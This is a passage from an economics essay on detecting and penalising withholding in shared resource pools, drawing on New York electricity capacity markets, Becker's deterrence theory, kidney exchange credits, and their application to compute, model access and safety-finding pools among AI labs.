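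The owners may have had a sound reason to close the plant but still have chosen the date for its effect on the price. An audit of only whether the plant was worth keeping would miss this. Timing mattered a great deal because rivals could replace the lost capacity if they had enough warning. The court dismissed complaints about the next two auctions partly because new suppliers had been able to enter by then. The union had also offered no evidence that the closure still affected the price.

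Patton and colleagues estimate that some old steam units on Long Island cost $128 to $147 per kilowatt-year to keep in service, while capacity prices there are now below the costs of much of the existing plant. An owner with only one such unit would have good reason to close it, and so would an owner with ten plants, who would also collect a higher price on the other nine. New York's test should clear both owners, even if the second welcomed the price rise. This seems right, since penalizing the larger owner would force it to run a plant at a loss when the smaller owner could close the same plant.

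### An invented case: a lab closes access to its model

In this invented example, an AI lab has let 40 outside research groups study the internal workings of its best model. On 1 June it ends access for all of them, saying someone could steal the model through a researcher's account. One group works for a competitor, and another is about to publish an unflattering safety evaluation.

There is no auction price to trigger an audit, but the closure clearly matters to the groups, since they cannot study this model's internal workings on another one. An auditor could ask whether a lab with no competitor among its users, and no bad evaluation on the way, would have closed the same access on the same day. Several records could help to answer it:

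| Record | Supports the security reason | Undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Security logs | An attempted theft through a researcher's account in May | No incident, or only one that the lab had already dealt with |
| Risk assessment | Security staff wrote it before the decision | Managers asked for it afterwards |
| List of users | Customers with equally deep access lost it too | Those customers kept it |
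| Plans for narrower measures | Staff tested supervised access and found it unsafe | Nobody considered closing only the affected accounts |
| Managers' messages | They discuss the threat | They discuss the competitor or the evaluation |

As in New York, the auditor should consider only what the lab knew on 1 June. If the attempted theft turned out in July to be a false alarm, the lab could still have been right to act. If the lab discovered a real theft in July, that would not justify a decision it had made in June for some other reason.

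The advance ruling would need more adaptation, because a lab under attack cannot wait 30 days for an answer. The lab can usually reverse a suspension of access, unlike the demolition of a power station, so it could suspend access immediately and send its evidence to the auditor within a few days. Advance rulings would suit planned withdrawals better, such as retiring an old model. Any clearance should expire quickly, since the lab may fix the weakness that justified it.

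Choosing who should judge is harder. The lab and the researchers both have an interest in the outcome, and showing the researchers the security logs might also reveal the weakness to an attacker. An outside security firm or a government institute could examine the logs in confidence, if it had the expertise and no stake in the result. It would also need the power to demand records. NYISO, by comparison, already has much of the market data and can refuse to give an advance ruling until a plant's owner supplies the rest. Even a well-placed auditor might defer to the lab too readily, because estimating the risk of a theft is probably harder than estimating the revenue of a power plant.

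Suppose the logs confirm that someone used one account to try to steal the model on 28 May, and the auditor also finds a message in which a manager is pleased that a competitor will lose access. The lab had both a real security reason and a strategic motive, so the auditor could compare the extent of the closure with the extent of the threat. Any careful lab might have closed the compromised account and suspended the others for three weeks while engineers fixed the problem. If 39 groups have their access back by December and only the competitor is still shut out, the May attack does little to explain the continued exclusion, unless the compromised account was the competitor's. The auditor could accept the first three weeks as justified and treat the remaining months as withholding.

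## How large must a penalty be, and whose loss should it reflect?

Once an auditor has found that a member withheld, someone has to decide how much the member should pay. Economists usually begin with what it gained. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in some other way. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, this leads to a simple condition. A penalty deters if

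chance of detection × penalty > gain from withholding.

The supplier in the first section gained 40 by keeping back ten of its 100 units. If detection is certain, any penalty above 40 will deter it. If the authorities catch only one withholder in ten, the penalty has to be above 400.

A small chance of a large penalty can therefore deter as well as a large chance of a small one, and it is cheaper, because investigations use up money while a fine only transfers it. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the research that followed Becker's essay, shows that in the simplest model the best fine takes everything the offender owns, and investigations are correspondingly rare. It then gives several reasons why this would be a bad policy in practice, including people's dislike of risk and the punishment of innocent people.

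The condition gives the smallest penalty that deters, but some conduct that harms others may still be worth allowing. Becker therefore wanted fines to equal the harm, and he applied this to agreements that restrain trade. If monopoly lowers welfare, as economists argue, the fine would exceed the gain and firms would give up such agreements. If some restraints are beneficial, as critics such as Joseph Schumpeter argued, firms would keep those and their fines would compensate everyone else. Because some offenders escape, the fine has to be larger than the harm, and the usual rule is to divide the harm by the chance of detection. Triple damages, as in American antitrust law, would be about right if one offender in three had to pay.

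### New York's formula

NYISO charges an owner that has withheld capacity

1.5 × rise in price × all the megawatts the owner controls in the zone.

The megawatts include those of the withheld plant and all those the owner is still selling. The penalty applies only if the price rise reaches the minimum given in the previous section. NYISO passes the money to the companies that supply electricity to consumers in the affected zone.

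In the example of the 100-unit supplier, the price rose from 5 to 6, so the penalty would be 1.5 × 1 × 100 = 150. The supplier gained 40, so this deters it if the chance of detection is above about 27%. A penalty equal to the extra 990 that buyers paid would deter it at about 4%. The comparison changes with the size of the supplier and its costs:

| Units owned (10 withheld) | Cost per unit | Gain | New York penalty | Detection needed | Detection needed if the penalty is 990 |
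|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 150 | 27% | 4% |
| 100 | 2 | 60 | 150 | 40% | 6% |
| 500 | 0 | 440 | 750 | 59% | 44% |
| 900 | 0 | 840 | 1,350 | 62% | 85% |

The New York penalty is smallest relative to the gain for the largest suppliers, which also have the most to gain. But as long as each unit sells for more than it costs to supply, the gain can't exceed the price rise multiplied by the owner's units. The penalty is therefore always more than one and a half times the gain, so a two-thirds chance of detection is always enough to make withholding unprofitable. NYISO may achieve that for the closure of a power station, which it can hardly overlook, although it may misjudge the reason. It is much less likely to do so for an invented breakdown.

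NYISO can calculate the price rise because a fixed curve sets the price, but no AI pool has a comparable curve. FERC's *Order on Clarification, Rehearing, and Compliance Filing* (2015) describes the curve for New York City. The price is at a reference level when capacity exactly meets the city's requirement, and it falls in a straight line to zero when capacity reaches 118% of the requirement. Between those points, removing capacity equal to 1% of the requirement raises the price by one-eighteenth of the reference level.

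The formula was also harsher at first. According to FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Further Order on Compliance Tariff Sheets* (2008), NYISO originally proposed a penalty of up to 1.5 times the whole price, multiplied by all the megawatts the supplier controlled. Our supplier could have owed as much as 900, or as much as 825 if the price had risen only to 5.50. The present formula would give 75 in the second case. Under the earlier version, a withdrawal that moved the price a lot would have drawn almost the same penalty as one that moved it a little.

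A supplier can shrink a penalty that counts only the megawatts it controls. Suppose our supplier lets another firm decide how to offer 80 of its units but keeps the income from them. It now controls 20 units, so its penalty falls to 30. Its gain from withholding is still 40, so withholding is profitable even if detection is certain. NYISO warned in 2008 that suppliers could use such contracts to evade its controls, and proposed counting any capacity from which a supplier kept the revenue. FERC rejected the wording because it went beyond what an earlier order had asked for.

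A supplier may also choose the form of withholding with the lowest penalty. In 2010 FERC told NYISO to make the penalty for failing to offer capacity the same as the penalty for exporting it uneconomically, as FERC recounts in the 2015 order. A pool for model access would need a similar rule, because a developer could otherwise offer terms that nobody would accept instead of refusing outright.

### Gain or harm

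The New York formula is close to a gain-based penalty, one computed from what the withholder earned, with 50% added. A harm-based penalty is computed from what others lost. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that harm is usually the better basis because authorities make mistakes. If someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the authority estimates the gain at $950, a gain-based penalty leaves the offender $50 ahead, whether the victims lost $2,000 or $200,000. With a harm-based penalty, the authority could underestimate the $200,000 loss by a very large amount and still deter the act.

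Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference with a million hypothetical people whose gains and harms vary independently between $1 and $100. People know in advance what mistake the authority will make. When the authority can misjudge each amount by up to a dollar, welfare falls 32% below its best possible level under gain-based penalties, and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. Even when estimates of harm can be wrong by $25, welfare falls only 4% under harm-based penalties. Gain-based penalties do badly because any underestimate of the gain makes the offence profitable.

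Adding a margin to the gain solves much of this problem. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a penalty set this way might even be better than a harm-based one, since smaller penalties cost less to impose. They cite a finding from the 1980s that legal costs in American injury cases other than car accidents were nearly a dollar for every dollar of liability. New York's formula is therefore reasonable for electricity, where the gain comes through a price that NYISO can calculate.

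A penalty based on the withholder's gain would work badly where that gain lies outside the pool. Suppose a lab withdraws ten processors from a free pool to delay a rival's product, and the delay is worth 500 to the lab. The lab earns nothing from the pool before or after the withdrawal, so the pool can't measure the gain from those earnings. It might instead estimate the gain from what the processors would cost to rent, say 10, and add New York's margin. The penalty would then be 15, or 3% of the true gain. To estimate the gain more accurately, the pool would have to know the lab's business plans and put a value on them, which is harder than observing the work the rival lost.

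### Whose loss?

Anyone estimating harm must first decide whose losses count. In the electricity example, buyers paid an extra 990 and also went without ten units. The buyers who dropped out as the price rose from 5 to 6 must have valued those units at between 5 and 6, so they lost about 0.50 on each, or 5 in total. Buyers therefore lost about 995 altogether, but the other sellers gained 900.

| Whose loss | Amount | Chance at which an equal penalty deters |
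|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 995 | 4% |
| Everyone except the withholder | 95 | 42% |
| Everyone, including the withholder | 55 | 73% |

For deterrence, the middle figure, 95, is the right starting point. A supplier that gains 40 and is certain to pay 95 ends up 55 worse off, which is exactly what society loses overall, so the supplier's interests match everyone else's. If the authorities catch only one withholder in ten, dividing 95 by that chance raises the penalty to 950. A penalty equal to the buyers' whole loss is therefore about right at that detection rate, and roughly ten times too high when detection is certain.

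A penalty of 95 would compensate buyers for less than a tenth of the 995 they lost. The rest went to sellers that had done nothing wrong, and a penalty on the withholder can't recover it from them.

A penalty can also be too small if it leaves out some people's losses. Suppose a lab would earn 100 as the only seller of a product, while two competing sellers would earn 30 each. By withholding something its rival needs, the lab gains 70 and the rival loses 30. A penalty equal to the rival's loss would not deter the lab even if detection were certain, because it omits customers' losses. Without competition, the sellers' total profit is 100 instead of 60, so customers lose at least the extra 40, and normally more because some of them stop buying. Adding their losses raises the penalty above 70, which makes withholding unprofitable. A pool that counts only its own members' losses will set the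 penalty too low when a member withholds to keep a competitor out of a market.

### A charge for the loss to others

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out a general way to charge people for the effect of their choices on everyone else. Applied to a pool, the charge for withholding is

total value to the others with the contribution − total value to the others without it.

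The figure of 95 above is a charge of this kind, called an externality charge because economists call the effect on others an externality.

In a compute pool the charge can behave very differently from the quantity withheld. Suppose a full pool holds 100 GPU-days (one GPU-day is the use of one graphics processor, the usual chip for AI work, for a day). Job B needs 80 GPU-days and is worth 90 to its owner. Job C needs 20 and is worth 20. Neither job is any use unless it runs in full. A third member, A, decides how much to hold back:

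| GPU-days withheld | Left in the pool | Job that runs | Value lost | Loss per GPU-day withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | B and C | 0 | – |
| 10 | 90 | B | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 80 | B | 20 | 1 |
| 30 | 70 | C | 90 | 3 |

Withholding 10 GPU-days prevents job C from running, a loss of 20. Withholding another 10 does no further harm, because the pool can still run B. Withholding 10 more prevents B from running, and although C can run again, the total loss rises to 90. No fixed price per GPU-day matches the harm at each of these amounts. A price of 2, for example, would charge a member twice the harm for withholding 20 GPU-days but only two-thirds of the harm for withholding 30.

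The charge also separates worthwhile withdrawals from wasteful ones without anyone having to investigate the reasons. If A has its own job that needs ten GPU-days and is worth 25, it will pay the charge of 20 and run the job, which raises the total value from 110 to 115. If the job is worth only 12, A will leave the machines in the pool.

But A would also pay the 20 if harming the owner of job C were worth 25 to it. Becker's approach counts this gain like any other. Polinsky and Shavell note in their survey that some writers object to counting gains from harmful acts, and that excluding them would call for stronger, possibly complete, deterrence. A pool that takes this view has to charge more than the harm when a member withdraws to hurt a rival, so it again has to audit the reason for the withdrawal.

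Another difficulty arises when several members withhold at once. If A and D each hold back 10 GPU-days, 80 remain and only B runs. Returning either member's ten would not be enough to run C as well, so each owes nothing, although together they destroyed 20 in value. If each holds back 15, 70 remain and C runs instead of B. Either member could have restored B by returning its 15, which would have raised the value from 20 to 90. Each therefore owes 70, for a total of 140, although together they destroyed 90. A pool could avoid both results by calculating the total loss from all the withheld compute and dividing it among the members responsible, but each member's charge would then no longer match the effect of its own decision.

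Calculating an externality charge requires knowing what every job is worth. *Efficient Defection* (Lengyel, 2025), a theoretical paper on sharing out allowances such as carbon permits, bases a penalty on quantities alone. The penalty is for hoarding, meaning claiming too much, and it rises with the share of the excess claims that other members' unused allowances cannot cover. If members claim 40 units too many and others leave 10 unused, the share is 75%. If others leave 40 unused, nobody pays. A compute pool could scale a charge for withholding with the shortage in the same way. This would spare members who withdraw machines when nobody needs them, but it would not reflect the jump in harm between 20 and 30 GPU-days.

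### Honest members who pay by mistake

An auditor will sometimes penalise a member that had a good reason to withdraw. This is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because a member that expects to pay whether or not it withholds has less reason to behave well. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell give the extra penalty that an offender can expect, compared with an innocent person, as

chance of investigation × penalty × (1 − a − b),

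where a is the probability that the authority clears someone guilty and b the probability that it penalises someone innocent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the 100-unit supplier faces an audit, and the penalty is 150. With a perfect auditor, withholding costs it 75 on average, far more than the gain of 40. If the auditor clears 30% of the guilty and penalises 20% of the innocent, the figure drops to 37.5 and withholding pays again.

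Raising the penalty restores deterrence, but innocent members also pay more, and honest members may become too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when people are unsure how an authority will judge them, they often take more care than is worthwhile. A university might leave its processors in the pool while its own researchers wait, because it fears that an auditor would not believe the researchers needed them.

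Better audits avoid both problems, and so do procedures that limit the damage from a mistake. In New York, a supplier that disputes a penalty can withhold payment until arbitration and any appeal to FERC are over. According to FERC, the generators' association IPPNY still objected in 2008 that penalties would begin to accrue before an owner had a chance to justify its decision. The advance rulings described in the previous section partly address this complaint, but only for owners that plan their withdrawals.

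### Members who can leave

Wrongful penalties matter more in a voluntary pool because honest members can leave. Suppose membership is worth 20 a year to a laboratory that never withholds, the laboratory has a 50% chance of being audited each year, and the auditor wrongly penalises one in ten of the innocent members it audits. With a penalty of 150, the laboratory expects to lose 7.5 a year and stays. With a penalty of 990, it expects to lose 49.5 a year and leaves, taking its processors. The larger penalty does more to deter withholding but could leave the pool with fewer processors.

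Polinsky and Shavell's survey covers the same problem in regulated activities rather than voluntary pools. Wrongful penalties discourage people from taking part, and higher fines make this worse. They mention subsidizing participation as a remedy. In the example, paying every member 30 a year would keep the laboratory in the pool. Withholders would receive the payment too, so it would not change the incentive to share. The pool could pay for it out of the penalties, which bring in an average of 49.5 from each honest member, but then it could not give all the penalty money to the victims.

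Because members can leave, a pool also can't take more from an offender than the offender would lose by leaving, which is the value of its future membership plus any deposit it has paid. With a 25% chance of detection, deterring a gain of 40 takes a penalty of more than 160. If membership is worth 20, the deposit would have to be more than 140, and many contributors would refuse to pay that much to share their machines. A notice period might be easier to accept, and it would give the other members time to find replacements if someone resigned in order to withhold everything at once.

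Sometimes an outside body has more power over members than the pool does. For instance, when a federal grant requires a campus to contribute to the Open Science Pool, the funder could ask for part of the grant back if the campus doesn't.

If penalties drive away useful members, it can be right to set them below the harm. Friedman's *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (1981) shows that "equal to the damage" and "enough to deter" are both special cases of a more general rule: the punishment should equal the net cost of changing the level of punishment so that one more crime occurs. Suppose a slightly milder penalty would lead to one more case of withholding, which harms others by 95, but would also keep honest members whose contributions are worth 60 to the pool. The net cost is 35, so the expected penalty should be 35. A supplier that gains 40 would then withhold, but the pool, counting the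 supplier's gain, would still be better off than if it had deterred the supplier and lost the honest members.

### Victims who gain from a complaint

Victims usually know best what they have lost, but they may also be competitors of the member that pays. In the GPU-days example, A owes 20 for withholding 10 GPU-days because job C could not run. If C's owner says the job was worth 60, A's charge rises to 60. C's owner pays nothing for this lie, even if the pool allocates its machines by the same method it uses to set the charge, because under that method a lie is penalized only if it changes which job runs. If C's owner claimed 95, the pool would run C instead of B, and C's owner would owe 90 for displacing B, though C is worth only 20.

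The exaggerated charge of 60 would still deter harmful withholding, but it would also deter legitimate withdrawals. A member with a job of its own worth 25 would leave its machines in the pool, and the total value would be 110 instead of 115. Polinsky and Shavell found that harm-based penalties tolerate large errors, but they assumed that overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, whereas competitors' errors would mostly be overestimates.

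Becker admitted that courts would make serious mistakes in measuring harm, but expected the errors to shrink as courts gained experience and developed rules of thumb. A pool can improve its estimates sooner by relying on values that members stated before anyone withdrew, when they had a reason not to exaggerate. If members bid for machine time with credits, for example, the bids already show how much C's owner was willing to give up for its job.

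Paying the penalty to the victims gives them more reason to exaggerate their losses and to complain about members that did nothing wrong. New York's grid operator, NYISO, largely avoids this by calculating the penalty from the auction price rather than from companies' claimed losses, and by sharing the money among all the companies serving consumers in the zone that month. A company can't increase its share by complaining, though all of them benefit if NYISO finds more withholding.

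Full compensation can also make victims careless. A laboratory that expects repayment for every delay has little reason to arrange backup machines. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the law generally limits compensation for victims who made no reasonable effort to reduce their losses, and a pool could do the same. It could instead pay all the penalties into a common fund, but then victims would have less reason to report withholding.

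In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell argue that private claims are most useful when victims know who harmed them. A researcher in a compute queue notices a delay but can't tell which member caused it, so the pool's own records are a better source than complaints. But a company that has lost access to a model knows who refused it, so complaints are worth encouraging in that case. A pool could do so by repaying the cost of a justified complaint, whatever the size of the penalty.

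## How can withheld goods be measured when no two are alike?

The penalties in the previous section are based on a quantity, such as ten missing megawatts or 30 GPU-days. This works for homogeneous goods, whose units are interchangeable. When the units differ, a member can supply the required number and still withhold most of the value.

Suppose a pool asks each member for half its processors. One member owns ten new processors and ten old ones, and a new one does three times as much work as an old one. If it contributes the ten old ones, it supplies half its processors but only a quarter of its computing power. A penalty per missing processor would be zero, because the member supplied the number requested.

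Asking for all 20 machines would not solve the problem. If each missing machine costs the member 2 a day, it will hand over every machine worth less than that to it and pay to keep the rest. A higher penalty brings in better machines, but the member always gives up the best ones last. A penalty high enough to bring those in would be far too high for an old machine that nobody in the pool wanted.

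### Kidneys that hospitals keep

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate one but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. In the United States, hospitals choose which pairs to submit to a national platform and which to match among their own patients. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues examined the country's kidney exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) and found that hospitals carried out 62% of them internally, without using any of the three big platforms.

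Blood type makes some pairs much more useful than others. A type O donor can give to patients of any blood type, but a type O patient can accept only an O kidney. A pair with an A patient and an O donor is therefore valuable to the other pairs, while a pair with an O patient and an A donor is hard to match. The valuable pair may need an exchange because the patient's antibodies would attack that particular donor's tissue. In a simple 2007 model that Agarwal and colleagues build on, adding a valuable pair to a large pool produces two extra transplants, while adding a hard-to-match pair produces none because many like it are already waiting.

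A hospital with two valuable pairs can swap their donors and get two transplants. If it submits both pairs to the platform, each has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only 1.6 transplants for its own patients. In the simple model, the platform could produce four transplants with the two pairs, but the other patients would be in other hospitals.

The records suggest that hospitals do keep such pairs. In exchanges within a hospital, 22.8% of O donors gave to patients with other blood types, which wastes the scarcest kidneys. On the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the largest platform, the figure was 6.5%, and about half of those kidneys went to patients whose antibodies made them very hard to match. Almost none of the kidneys in the hospitals' internal cases went to such patients. Woodbury and Stewart's *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*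 describes a survey in which 57% of the transplant professionals who responded said there was not enough incentive to submit pairs they could match internally.

A shortage of blood type O donors in a pool would be weaker evidence of selective contribution. Van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* that most exchange registries have too few O donors for a biological reason. An O donor's blood type is always compatible with the intended patient's, so most can donate directly and never need an exchange. With a benchmark based on the general population, this shortage would look like selective contribution.

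By the definition used so far, the hospital with two valuable pairs is not withholding, because it would lose 0.4 of a transplant by sharing them and does not profit from the shortage elsewhere. A fine would punish it for looking after its patients. It makes more sense to change the reward first, so that the hospital no longer loses by sharing.

### What each pair adds

The right reward for a pair depends on its marginal product, the number of extra transplants the whole pool achieves when the pair joins. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this by simulating NKR day by day, using the 1,930 submissions that hospitals made between April 2012 and December 2014. These were 1,265 pairs, 501 patients without a donor, and 164 altruistic donors, who offer a kidney to a stranger.

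In the simulation, submissions arrive at random at the rates in the data. Each day an algorithm picks the best available set of exchanges, using the platform's own priorities. Doctors and laboratories then check each proposed transplant, and some patients and donors leave before they find a match. To calculate the marginal product of one kind of submission, Agarwal and colleagues changed its arrival rate slightly, ran the simulation again and divided the change in transplants by the change in submissions.

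One weakness is that they had no detailed data on how often the checks failed. They assumed two rounds of checks, each lasting two weeks and stopping a fifth of the proposed transplants, because these values best reproduced the platform's real match rates and waiting times.

They also proved what reward would serve the hospitals best as a group:

reward = marginal product − adjustment.

The adjustment stops the platform from promising more transplants than it can produce. It averaged only about 0.0002 transplants per submission at NKR's size, so the platform could ignore it and pay the marginal product. In practice, the reward for submitting a pair was the chance that the pair's own patient would get a kidney, which is very different:

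| Submission | Marginal product | Reward in practice | Net points under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic O donor | 1.74 | 0.93 | +1.88 |
| Valuable pair, patient with few antibodies | 1.34 | 0.80 | +0.68 |
| Hard-to-match pair, patient with few antibodies | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.86 |

The last column shows how a points system could close the gap. A hospital would earn points only when the platform uses its submission, because awarding them on submission would tempt hospitals to register pairs just for the points. It would spend one point whenever one of its patients receives a kidney. Since some submissions never lead to a transplant, the platform would divide the marginal product by the chance of a match. A valuable pair would therefore earn 1.34 / 0.80, or about 1.68 points, leaving the hospital with 0.68 after it spends one point on the kidney for that pair's patient.

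This changes the decision of the hospital with two valuable pairs. It can still expect 1.6 transplants for those patients, and it also gains about 1.1 points to spend on patients who are hard to match. Together these are worth almost 2.7 transplants, compared with two from an internal swap.

Agarwal and colleagues found that nine categories, based mainly on blood type, antibodies and whether the patient came with a donor, predicted the marginal products well. A hospital could therefore look up its reward in a short table, and the platform would not have to value every patient separately.

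### Rewards and costs

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing the market's failures would add 240 to 500 transplants a year to a total of about 800, an increase of 30% to 63%. The main reason is that larger exchanges produce more transplants per donor. NKR produced 0.51 per donor, compared with an estimated 0.16 for a median hospital working alone with about nine donors a year. The upper estimate assumes that every exchange could be as productive as NKR, and the lower one makes much more cautious assumptions.

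Better rewards would provide only part of this gain, perhaps 55 to 120 transplants a year. That range is uncertain because the data did not show how strongly hospitals respond to rewards. The rest depends on fixing a second failure, in which hospitals pay most of the costs of joining a platform but receive little of the benefit. The study values a transplant at about $1.1 million to society and uses $50,000 as an illustrative value to the hospital. If submitting a pair costs the hospital $10,000 in fees, tests and staff time, that is a fifth of what a transplant is worth to it.

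A ban on internal exchanges could therefore backfire. Suppose the platform matches half of all pairs, so submitting a pair is worth $25,000 to the hospital. If submitting it costs $30,000, a hospital barred from matching its own pairs will stop doing exchanges, unless the regulator can also force it to submit those pairs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that insurers could subsidise the cost of taking part.

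The National Kidney Registry (NKR) has since changed its rules. *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2021) reports that NKR gives hospitals positive credits for easy-to-match pairs and negative credits for hard ones. NKR's *Member Center Requirements* also forbid a hospital to run a deficit in the number of chains it has started (a chain is a series of transplants that usually begins with an altruistic donor). These rules are an improvement, although Agarwal and colleagues did not think NKR based its first experiments with credits on marginal products. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) still describes kidney exchange as fragmented.

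### Three ways to value unlike contributions

Marginal product is the most accurate measure of what a pool loses, but calculating it requires a good model of the whole pool. Two methods that take less work are conversion to a standard unit and replacement cost.

A standard unit works if everyone roughly agrees how much better one item is than another. Weight was a bad unit for Feeding America, which distributes donated food to food banks across the United States. In 2005 it let food banks bid for food with an invented currency called shares. According to the American Economic Association, a food bank could then get seven pounds of cheaper food, such as snacks, in place of one pound of cereal or meat. This conversion rate came from the bids, so nobody had to set it.

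Food banks could also offer their own surplus for shares, which the Manhattan Institute says added about 12 million pounds of food a year. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, reports that the total supply rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the change. The shares may not have caused all of this increase, but the timing fits the idea that members contribute more when they get credit for the value of what they give.

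A fixed conversion table is riskier. If a pool counts a new processor as two old ones when it is worth three, members will meet their quotas with old ones. The pool needs to update the table regularly, or members will again contribute whatever the table overvalues.

Replacement cost is the price of getting an equivalent elsewhere. If a laboratory can rent a substitute machine for 30 in time to finish a job worth 90, the missing machine costs it 30. This method requires no information about the job, but it works only if a substitute can be bought or rented. It could not be used for kidneys, because buying one is illegal. It can also overstate the harm, since a machine that nobody needed that day still has a rental price.

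### Contributions that need each other

Marginal products can add up to more than the pool produces. Suppose a pool contains only one valuable pair, with a type A patient and a type O donor, and one hard-to-match pair, with a type O patient and a type A donor. Together they make one swap, which is two transplants. If either pair is missing, there are none, so each pair has a marginal product of two, and the marginal products sum to four. If both hospitals withheld their pairs and each was penalized for what its pair would have added to the full pool, the penalties would cover four transplants when only two were lost.

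The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result, avoids this. It imagines the members joining one at a time, works out what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For a member p of a pool with n members,

Shapley value of p = sum over all groups S without p of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with p) − v(S)],

where s is the number of members in S and v is what a group can achieve by itself. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before p. In the example, whichever pair comes first adds nothing and the other adds two, so each pair has a Shapley value of one. With two members, the formula reduces to what a member could achieve alone plus half of what they gain by joining, as *The Operational Impact of Registry size, Cycle length, and Blood Type Distribution* (2020) shows.

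Adding a second hard-to-match pair changes all the values except the marginal product of the valuable pair:

| | Marginal product, two pairs | Shapley value, two pairs | Marginal product, three pairs | Shapley value, three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Hard-to-match pair | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second hard-to-match pair | – | – | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

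The Shapley value gives the second hard-to-match pair some credit, even though the pool would lose nothing without it. It also gives the valuable pair less than the pool would lose without that pair. Marginal product is therefore the better basis for penalizing one member's decision to withhold. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a loss that several members caused together. In the GPU-days example, where two members together owed 140 for destroying 90, it would charge each of them 45.

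The overcounting largely disappears in a big pool, but it may not in a pool with five members. NKR could ignore the adjustment because it received more than 500 donors a year, and at that size the marginal products add up to almost exactly the number of transplants.

Computing the Shapley value is laborious because it requires the output of every possible group. Benedek and colleagues computed it for simulated exchanges of up to 15 countries, which have 32,768 possible groups. A pool of 40 members would have about a trillion, so it would have to estimate the average from a sample of the orders in which members could join. The simulations also compared the Shapley value with simpler methods, including one that gives each country what it could achieve alone and divides the gains from cooperation in proportion to marginal products. When the Shapley value set each country's target number of transplants,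 the actual numbers were within about 0.5% of the targets on average. With the worst method, they stayed within 1.23%. These results measure how easily an exchange can meet the targets, not whether the targets are fair or prevent withholding. Still, they give a small pool little reason to insist on the Shapley value.

### What varies in AI pools

Each AI good varies in its own way, which limits the methods a pool can use:

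| | What varies | Standard unit | Replacement cost | Marginal product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip type, network, location, timing | Reasonable for similar machines | Rental price, if machines are available | Can be simulated from the job queue |
| Model access | Depth, duration | Only for ordinary queries | Price of another model, if one would do | Expert judgement of the lost work |
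| Safety findings | Novelty, reliability, urgency | None that is hard to game | Cost of rediscovery, often misleading | Estimate of the harm avoided, after disclosure |

Compute is the easiest of the three to value because it has a rental market, but traders do not treat all processors as one good. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for Nvidia's H100 chip and another for its B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month.

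One hour on an H100 can also differ from another. Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* gives the example of an hour that could come from a chip in one of two hardware formats, on a spot or reserved basis, from a large or specialist cloud company, in the United States or Asia. CF Benchmarks publishes an index for just one of these combinations, the on-demand rent of a single H100 in the SXM format, and says no single reference price is widely established. A pool could use such an index as the replacement cost of an ordinary machine.

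The rent of a single chip is little help in valuing a network of them. If a training job needs 64 closely linked processors and two members each own 32 in the same building, either member can stop the job by withdrawing, as in the kidney swap. Another 32 processors scattered over several cities would be a poor substitute. Location can also matter for legal reasons, such as when a hospital's data must not leave the country. Timing matters because a machine available the night before a deadline may be worth much more than the same machine a day later.

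A compute pool could estimate marginal products much as Agarwal and colleagues did. It already records which jobs arrived, what they needed and when each machine was available, so it could rerun the queue with the withheld machines added back. The simplest measure would be the number of extra jobs that finish on time. This counts all jobs as equally valuable, a more doubtful assumption than it is for transplants.

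Scaling a penalty by machine speed would be simpler, much like the benchmark units that scientific computing uses. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) analyses a queueing model in which users crowd onto the fastest servers. It adds a penalty proportional to each server's speed, so a server four times as fast as the slowest one carries four times the penalty factor. With identical users, this shifts work towards slower servers, but it reduces total delay only under further conditions. The model concerns overuse, and its users have no servers of their own to withhold. A pool could apply the same scaling to withheld machines, but the scaling would still miss differences in network, location and timing.

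Model access is harder to measure on a single scale, because a large amount of shallow access does not add up to deep access. A developer could let 1,000 researchers run ordinary queries for a year but refuse the ten who need to examine the model's internal workings. The developer would look generous if access were counted in researcher-days. Access can also be too short, since six weeks may be almost useless for a study that takes four months.

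If another model would serve as well, its price is a fair measure of what was withheld. A model with public weights may be enough for research on how language models work in general. But a test of whether the withheld model is safe can't be run on a substitute, so the pool would have to ask experts what the study could have achieved, preferably using a research plan that the group wrote before it was refused access. The experts should also consider who else has access, because a tenth group running the same tests adds less than the first.

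Counting safety findings would be worse than not measuring them, because a lab could split one result into five reports, or share a stream of minor flaws and keep the serious one. The value of a finding also depends heavily on what other labs already know, and can disappear once a competitor publishes the same result. Reliability matters too, because a false alarm can waste months of other people's work. A lab that spends two weeks checking a result before sharing it may therefore be helping the pool, though two weeks may be far too long if attackers are already using the flaw.

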